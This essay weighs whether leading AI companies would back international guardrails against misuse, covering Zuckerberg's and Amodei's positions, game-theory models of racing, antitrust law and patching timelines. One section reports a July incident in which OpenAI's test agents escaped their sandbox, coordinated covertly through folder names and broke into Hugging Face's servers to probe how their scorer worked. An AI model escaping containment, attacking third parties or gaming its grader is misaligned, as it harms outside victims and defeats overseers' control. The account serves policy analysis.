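# Will leading AI developers support international "balance of power" guardrails against bad actors?

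## The question, the companies and what would count as support

International guardrails for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, technical limits or institutions that several states adopt together, either to stop people from doing serious harm with AI or to keep the AI itself under human control. Governments would have to agree on them, but the few companies that train the most capable systems can help an agreement pass or defeat it by lobbying. In 2026 the chief executives of these companies began to say publicly what they would accept, and they disagree.

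Mark Zuckerberg wants as many people as possible to have superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on August 10, he argues that defenders will then outweigh attackers. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Both men talk about balance and are concerned with bad actors, meaning people, groups or states that would use AI to do serious harm. How far either company would go to support a binding international arrangement is a separate question, and it was fairly abstract for much of the year.

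### The July attack on Hugging Face

The question became less abstract in July, after an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that runs commands on a computer by itself over many steps) a vulnerable program and the task of stealing a hidden string from it. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models.

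The agents could install software packages through a shared service. From July 8 they used it to leave each other messages in folder names, and they exploited a flaw in the same service to reach the public internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained access to production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced the link on July 21.

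According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but their reasoning transcripts show that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool had flagged unusual network activity on June 27, during an earlier run, and that its staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw no need to stop the run.

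OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and added that other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities. That prediction turned discussion of a laboratory accident into an argument about terrorists and criminals. One week after the disclosure, Zuckerberg argued for wide access in the Wall Street Journal (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of capabilities and gave the July attack as one of his reasons (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

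### The companies and their vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's London-based AI laboratory), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and national security, Kyle Chan writes that laboratories in these two countries develop the vast majority of the world's top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are there too. An agreement without China would therefore leave out one of the two most important countries.

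Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests, so they can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta did this in August with Muse Glimmer, which it bills as one of the best performers of its size, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The security analyst David Wroe points out in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that users who hold the weights can strip out the safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model because it does not know where all the copies are, so any guardrail on open weights has to work before release.

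Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Rule-makers like it because they can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in June would apply to models above a compute threshold.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, could make that yardstick unreliable. Amodei thinks this has begun across the industry, though people are still involved. Zuckerberg describes an extreme thought experiment in his essay, in which a system that kept improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of electricity. A developer with a small share of the world's hardware could then overpower everyone else combined. If anything like this happened, limiting hardware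 would no longer limit capability, and distributing chips evenly would not ensure a balance of power.

The last distinction is between voluntary pledges, which a company makes and can later revise, and binding agreements, which create legal duties between states. Companies do not sign these agreements but are bound by the domestic laws that states pass to carry them out. A company can therefore support a treaty only through what it urges governments to do, what it lets inspectors see and what it gives up before the treaty takes effect.

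Amodei makes a decent case for starting with pledges. When Anthropic wrote its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that a fixed list can omit some of the biggest risks, while requirements that barely matter may take 95 percent of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. But that freedom also makes a pledge nearly worthless to competitors, who cannot be sure it will still hold next year. By June Amodei had come to support binding regulation, arguing that the risks were now clear enough to write rules for.

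### Misuse and loss of control

People who argue about AI safety often treat two dangers, misuse and loss of control, as one. In misuse, somebody with bad intentions uses a working AI system to do harm. Chan's examples include hundreds of agents attacking a bank or a power company in parallel, and a small group without expert training getting step-by-step help with a biological weapon. He worries about "safety arbitrage," where such a group looks for the country whose models have the weakest restrictions. In loss of control, the AI does something that nobody asked for.

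Misuse and loss of control have different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that preventing misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He writes that preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

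The July attack was a loss of control with no bad actor behind it, so a rule to keep AI away from terrorists would not have stopped it. It is still indirectly relevant to misuse, because a criminal with a downloadable model of the same ability could deliberately attempt what OpenAI's agents did by accident.

Zuckerberg's answer to both dangers is to distribute power widely. The technology newsletter Platformer objects that this redefines safety as a question of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. That is a little unfair, because his essay has a whole section on keeping control of superintelligence. But the main remedy in that section also concerns how power is divided, since it calls for people to direct the great majority of the world's AI computing. A company can take one danger seriously and worry little about the other, so a statement of support means little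 until it is clear which danger the company has in mind.

### What "balance of power" refers to

PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in Zuckerberg's essay. The phrase refers to at least five relationships there, and to two more in Amodei's June essay.

- Between individuals and institutions, it means that ordinary people with capable AI can hold their own against businesses and governments.
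- Between defenders and bad actors, it means that police, armies and security engineers command more computing power than the attackers, and sometimes better models.
- Between nations, it means that the United States and its allies stay ahead of rivals such as China.
- Between people and AI, it means that people direct most of the computing, so that no AI system can overrule them.
- Between AI systems, it means that many agents and several laboratories' models, with different values, keep one another in check.
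- Between state and society, Amodei's concern is that legal limits stop a government from turning AI on its own citizens.
- Between companies and governments, he wants checks on each because he trusts neither with sole control.

A balance of power ordinarily means an arrangement in which no party is strong enough to act unchecked. Several of these senses don't fit that definition. Zuckerberg wants defenders always to have the upper hand and America to lead. Both are calls for superiority, and it is hard to see why a Chinese developer or the Chinese government would endorse American leadership. A person can also support a guardrail in one sense of the term and oppose one in another. In the same essay, Zuckerberg supports export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips to certain countries, and opposes most limits on what individuals may do with a model.

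### Six levels of support

Since almost every company head is in favour of safety in general, it helps to sort support by how much it commits the company to. From weakest to strongest:

1. Endorsing a principle. Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted, came with no specific policy.
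2. Signing a voluntary pledge. In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
3. Offering to comply if rivals do. The nearest example is the part of Amodei's plan, in the summary that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives, under which companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits to the rate of progress.
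4. Lobbying for binding rules. Anthropic helped to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.
5. Accepting outside inspection. OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, work on its premises for six days after the July attack.
6. Bearing a cost before rivals are bound. OpenAI delayed frontier training runs after the same attack, when no competitor had any duty to do likewise.

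The forms of support are ranked by how much a company stands to lose if it is insincere. A company loses nothing by endorsing a proposal that goes nowhere, but breaking a pledge is embarrassing. A conditional offer commits a company to a specific sacrifice if its rivals accept, and a company that lobbies for a law might become bound by it. Inspectors find problems and publish them. Money or time that a company gives up early is lost whatever the others do. The middle of the ranking is arguable, because a detailed pledge can require more of a company than vague support for a bill.

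Some cases look stronger than they are. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement urging the US government to back international work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also quotes signatories who disagree about the substance, including a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. The statement belongs on the lowest level because it calls for the ability to slow development without committing any company to do so. It also concerns automated AI research running ahead of human control, and is very little evidence of what the signatories would accept against terrorists. Zuckerberg's promise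 that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria for releasing models is a real change, but those directors sit on the company's own board, so their approval is not outside inspection.

Even METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI at the company's invitation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact any non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their judgment calls in drafting were influenced by not wanting to scare companies off future investigations. They stand by their conclusions and report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators employee-level access, which would go much further.

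A company's level of support can also vary from rule to rule. Anthropic's lobbying has produced state laws, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would require developers to hire independent evaluators. This doesn't settle whether the company would back a treaty that bound both it and its Chinese rivals. Self-interest also makes support harder to interpret, since export controls on chips for China mostly burden the competitors of the American developers that endorse them.

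The top level is the hardest to judge, because a sacrifice that a company could not have avoided is poor evidence of support. OpenAI's delay may have been restraint, or it may have been what any company would do after its own test agents had just taken over one of its research clusters. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this line in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it is sometimes true but says that at other times the company has not done the right thing. He also thinks that in some cases circumstances left it little choice.

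## Why AI companies race and what would let them slow down

A company has little choice about its speed when its rivals will not slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to do so was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and examines why coordination is hard when both men say they want it. A game with two companies and four numbers captures most of the difficulty.

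### A game with two companies

Each company decides once whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's decision. The table shows the payoff to the company that is choosing, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing leaves a company better off whatever its rival does. The company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing if its rival paces, and 2 by racing and 1 by pacing if its rival races. Both companies can work this out, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the four payoffs.

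If an inspector catches a racing company with probability p and imposes a penalty F, in the same units as the payoffs, racing against a pacing rival is worth 4 − p × F on average. Pacing is worth 3, so it is at least as good as racing when p × F is at least 1. The same condition holds against a racing rival, where racing is worth 2 − p × F and pacing is worth 1. The penalty must therefore be at least 1 if the inspector always catches a racing company, 2 if the chance is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten. If the chance is low enough, the required penalty exceeds what the company owns, and nobody can collect it in full.

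The best choice can also change without penalties. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a catastrophe would hurt the racer too. A company now does better to pace if its rival paces (3 against 2.5), but still does better to race if its rival races (2 against 1). Its choice therefore depends on q, the chance it gives that its rival will pace. Pacing is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 0.5q. Pacing is worth more when 1.5q is greater than 1, which means q must be above two thirds. A company that puts the chance at 60 percent would still race, even though it thinks its rival will probably pace.

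Trust and penalties can also substitute for each other. Setting p × F at 0.5 was too weak to change anything in the original game, but here it lowers the payoff from racing by half a point and reduces the trust a company needs from two thirds to one third. So even fairly poor inspection may be worth having, as long as the companies fear a catastrophe.

Much of the dispute is about whether they are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, which it describes as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing leaves less room for caution, that advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the terms used here, a company that races lowers its own q.

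The game leaves out several things. There are more than two frontier developers, and a single holdout could spoil the bargain for the rest. Real companies choose again every month, can respond to one another, and can slow down a little or a lot. A catastrophe would presumably also hurt the companies when both race, and if the payoff in that case fell from 2 to 1.5, the trust needed would drop to one half. The table also counts only the companies' gains and losses, so the public could badly want both to pace even where both would rather race. The game also has no bad actors, and a criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model would still have it if two companies slowed down.

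### What the formal work adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

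When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of that reduction divided by µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of hostility between teams. But lowering s also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the 1 out of n cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the risk disappears. The exact figures depend on an invented scale, so only the direction of the effects matters. In most versions of the model, more teams and more hostility mean more danger.

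Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the risk rises when teams can see each other's capabilities. For the same two hostile teams, it goes from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five factors that would make cooperation between developers more likely. They correspond closely to the numbers in the game: high trust (a high q), a large shared gain when everybody cooperates (the 3), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 1), a small gain for one that cheats (the 4) and a large shared loss when nobody cooperates (the 2). Anyone who wants companies to slow down can therefore work on any of the five, and only some of them require a treaty. The paper proposes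 correcting misconceptions about AI development, doing joint research, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies for keeping to safety standards.

Askell and colleagues also consider why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too want to reach the market early. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies pay for most of the harm they cause. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Zuckerberg made a similar point about AI in September, saying that laboratories have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour themselves because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Askell and colleagues had answered this argument seven years earlier, saying that customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is and that many of the people it could harm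 are not customers. The July attack fits their answer fairly well, since the company that was broken into was not the one running the test.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their development speed, instead of choosing only once. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

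The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level, which the paper condenses into a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either firm can guarantee itself the payoff of a mutual race by racing, whatever its rival does, and at this level of danger that payoff beats pacing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
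- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an endless race is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains from a short spell of safety.

For example, with g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the paper's example, the danger is 0.9, almost high enough to end the race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and one that races from the start earns 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing.

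Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience does the same when the danger grows with the gap. But if the risk rises linearly with the gap, the racing outcome persists even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In the paper, each firm can keep a new AI model to itself for a fixed time before releasing it. In the middle range, if the risk stays low enough even when capabilities are far ahead of safety, pacing lasts only if that delay is short, because a long delay lets a cheating firm build a big lead before anyone notices. The delay is a plausible assumption, since roughly 95 percent of the agents in the July test ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

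*Racing to Ruin*, from July, models a bleaker version in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If firms tend to find out too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. If they have too little trust that their rival is rational, racing until disaster is the only outcome. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

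I think these results differ from the finding that information is dangerous because the models describe different situations. In the 2013 model, teams race once and make one choice, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. In the 2026 models, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up in turn, and the prospect of that keeps both slow. The later models seem closer to an industry that releases new systems every few months, though they would fit less well if one company could pull away for good.

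### What racing is worth in money

Anthropic's figures are the best available because it went public on November 19. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined. It also reports that the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month.

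That month's growth gives a rough idea of the size of one unit in the game. If Anthropic fell two months behind by slowing down alone, its annualized revenue would be about $20 billion lower than it could have been, at October's rate of growth. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to be about $40 billion to deter cheating, more than twice the company's third-quarter revenue. The $20 billion is probably too high an estimate of lost sales, because some of the growth would have come from existing models anyway. Revenue is also not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

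It may be far too low as an estimate of what investors care about. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest stock-market debut on record, and another $26 billion privately. That valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which had put about $1.5 billion into the company, expects most of the value to go "to whoever is at the frontier". If falling behind the frontier cut the company's valuation by even a tenth, the loss would be about $150 billion.

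In October some investors thought $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion was a fair price for Anthropic. The final price was lower, but AI shares in general had come under pressure, so it is hard to say how much of the difference had to do with safety. Still, Anthropic held a record share sale two months after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Either the buyers didn't expect a slowdown or they didn't think it would cost them much.

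The spending commitments add to this pressure. Khaleej Times puts them at nearly $900 billion, about eleven times the October run rate. Business Today reports that Anthropic took on $417 billion of commitments after the end of 2025, under agreements lasting from one to twenty years. A company that slows down still has to pay for its data centres. It could use them to serve customers with its existing models, so the contracts create more pressure to sell than to train new models. But now that the company is public, its shareholders may want it to do both.

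Comparable accounts for OpenAI are not public. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more according to Clubic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not list in 2026 while it continues its safety efforts, and Khaleej Times expects a listing as early as 2027. Safety may not be the only reason for the delay, as other companies were postponing their listings too. Shares of companies that went public in 2026, excluding the two largest, had fallen 4 percent on average by October.

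### How long a lead lasts

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg gives a reason for never slowing down. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months, but that people always want the most advanced model, overall or at a given price, "so maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." He concludes that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He gives no data for either claim.

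The evidence that leads are short is stronger than the evidence that they are valuable. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was ascendant for much of 2026 and that OpenAI had regained sales momentum by October, so the commercial lead changed hands within a year. Customers do seem to move quickly. In September, Reuters cited figures from Ramp, a corporate expense platform, showing that OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, took about 13 percent of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable about 8 percent.

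Yet Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October, the month after those figures came out, even though its quarterly growth had slowed from about 140 percent to about 45 percent. Many customers also care about price, so a two-month lead matters less to them. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. Sales are an indirect measure of how much a lead matters, since contracts and habit also affect them, and Ramp's figures compare single models while Anthropic sells several. Still, they suggest that being two months behind costs a company a good deal of money without forcing it out of the market.

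Another, more general reason for doubt is that companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and often do better than it did, as Askell and colleagues point out. If rivals absorb every innovation within months, a company that falls a month behind should be able to catch up just as quickly. Zuckerberg himself acknowledges that American labs may sometimes be ahead by more than a few months, and that taking longer could then lead to safer solutions.

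His argument is stronger for recursive self-improvement. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't let its system direct substantial compute towards this "will inherently fall behind." If self-improvement compounds, a small lead grows and the company behind never catches up. Askell and colleagues note that such a race may be closer to a one-shot game, which would reduce the incentive to cooperate because firms couldn't punish a cheat in a later round. The threat of punishment that keeps firms slow in the 2026 models would then have little effect.

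But the claim is about a laboratory that holds back while others don't, which is the payoff of 1 in the table, so it isn't an argument against everyone holding back together. Zuckerberg wants Meta and others to build enough compute to keep up on self-improvement, and wants the laboratories to coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. Amodei would rather have a speed limit from the start, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Nobody has measured how quickly self-improvement compounds, so the two men are in effect making different guesses about how much a company would gain by cheating.

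### The obstacle in competition law

In the United States, AI companies that wanted to slow down together would run into the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress.

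Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies' own statements had put them in a difficult position, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and much less at the motive. He thinks they should have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law protects restraints necessary to a legitimate collaboration.

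The European Commission once fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to reduce emissions more than the law required. The case is an awkward precedent for an agreement among AI companies to slow down. Although the carmakers agreed to be less clean than they could have been, which is the opposite of a safety agreement, they also agreed not to improve a product as fast as they could, as AI companies would under a pacing agreement.

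It doesn't help that the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

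In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

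Much of this disagreement is about what the companies would agree to. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter saying that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. But Mondaq adds that this policy doesn't necessarily cover an agreement about the pace of development or release dates. Lehane could therefore be right about conversations between companies even if Amodei needs permission for an agreement to limit the pace of development.

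Let k be the legal cost that a company expects from signing a pacing agreement. A company that signs bears this cost whether it cheats or not, so k doesn't change the temptation to cheat. It does affect whether signing is worthwhile, because the payoff is 3 − k from pacing together and 2 from racing. If k is greater than 1, nobody signs. A waiver permitting the agreement would reduce k to zero, but the agreement would still hold only if p × F is at least 1 or the companies trust each other enough.

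How far k falls also depends on the form the permission takes. An exemption passed by Congress would bind the courts. Agency guidance, or a Justice Department review of a particular plan, mostly indicates what the government intends to do, and private parties could still sue. None of these would protect the companies from the European Commission.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid most of the problem, because companies would not need to agree on anything with their rivals. The law could also set a penalty for violations. A company that sincerely wants to slow down therefore has a good reason to lobby for regulation, but so does a large company that wants to keep smaller ones out, which worries Ferguson. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver.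 A U.S. waiver also would not slow down Chinese developers.

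## Wide access to AI as a check on bad actors

Zuckerberg's plan for restraining bad actors doesn't require anyone to slow down, so it avoids the prisoner's dilemma, the antitrust problem and the question of what Chinese developers would do. If he is right that giving everybody powerful AI keeps terrorists and criminals in check, there is also much less need for an international agreement on misuse.

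### The argument

In his essay for Meta, he writes that no technical method can align one system with everybody's conflicting values, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however good its makers' intentions. He thinks people with competing interests keep one another in check, and he wants AI to work the same way. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, he thinks the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, people would use it to repair their own systems.

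These examples show that equal access is better than a monopoly, which few people dispute. They don't show whether equal access is better than giving the strongest tools to trusted defenders first. A court also has a judge and hears both sides before it acts, while the victim of a cyberattack usually gets no warning.

Zuckerberg argues that defenders are stronger than criminals and terrorists. People in a free society have always had tools that can do harm, he writes, but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, they will also have more compute, which will let them get more out of the same models, and they will sometimes have better models. He concludes that restricting what individuals can do with AI would be a mistake because it would take protection away from the many small systems that no government will secure, and would concentrate power.

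The two examples are in some tension, because lawyers keep each other honest by being equal, while police keep order by being stronger. Zuckerberg's examples can be reconciled if everybody gets the same models and defenders get more compute. But then the extra compute restrains criminals, and wide access to models helps only if it benefits defenders more than attackers.

Defenders can have more compute in total than attackers and still have less where an attack happens. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much as attackers but must protect 1,000 organisations, each with its own systems. If they spread it evenly, each organisation has a tenth of the compute that attackers can direct at any one of them. Defenders do much better if all 1,000 run the same software, because they need to find a flaw only once and can copy the fix to everybody. So the argument is strongest for widely used software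 and weakest for old or unusual systems.

### What Zuckerberg asks for

His main proposal is that frontier developers give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They would also lend technical staff, so that engineers could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the model. He wants developers to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. He wants governments to counter biological and chemical weapons by controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. He prefers close collaboration to a fixed review process with a timetable.

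Zuckerberg proposes no treaty, no international inspection and no limit on AI that a foreign government would have to observe. The American government could adopt all his proposals alone. He can't be placed on the scale of support in the first section because he offers no international guardrail. Sharing checkpoints would require some sacrifice from Meta, but he presents it as a duty for all the leading laboratories and doesn't promise that Meta will go first.

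Early access for the government is a form of unequal access. Zuckerberg goes further and suggests that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. He therefore agrees with many of the people he criticises that defenders benefit from a head start, but disagrees with them about how long it should last and who should have it.

### What a head start is worth against cyberattack

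Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after t days is 0.5^(t/30). If attackers have the same tools as defenders and need 2 days to prepare, about 95 percent of systems are still exposed when they strike. If defenders have a 60-day head start, that share falls to about 24 percent.

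The 30 days is a round number, but it isn't far from real figures. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and fully patched only 26 percent of them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts individual systems instead, using more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. By that count, 35 percent were still open after 28 days, and about 9 percent had no prospect of a fix any time soon.

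The simple model has no such tail, but a rough way to add one is to assume that owners never patch 9 percent of systems. To match the 35 percent still unpatched at day 28, they must then halve the number of unpatched systems among the rest about every 15.5 days. The table shows the share still exposed two days after the head start ends.

| Head start | Half patched every 30 days | With 9 percent never patched |
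|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% |
| 14 days | 69% | 53% |
| 60 days | 24% | 15% |
| 120 days | 6% | 9% |

In both versions, defenders without a head start have hardly begun when the attack comes. A long head start helps a great deal, but in the second version it can't reduce exposure below 9 percent, so waiting beyond a few months achieves very little.

Defenders may have less than two days to respond once a flaw is disclosed. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in less than 10 hours. Attackers used to need weeks to work out a flaw from its fix, which automatically gave defenders a head start. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview model 18 published fixes for the Firefox browser. It built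 eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The researchers work for Anthropic and tested one component of the browser in isolation. A real attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

Firefox's developers also publish fixes in its source code before users receive them, and the median gap for the fixes in the test was 19 days. Nobody can install the update during that time, so every user remains exposed. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but an open-weight one can now do similar work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), had turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000.

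Zuckerberg could answer that AI will speed up patching too. In the simple model, though, cutting exposure to 25 percent without a head start would require patching half of all vulnerable systems every day. Microsoft's automatic patching service, which is probably on the faster side, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's computers. Much of the delay isn't caused by a lack of intelligence. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that technical teams have to test updates to avoid crashes and that many fixes require downtime.

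In the long term, he hopes AI will make most of the world's code verifiably secure, leaving much less to patch. That may well happen, but he gives no date, and the patching problem concerns the years before then.

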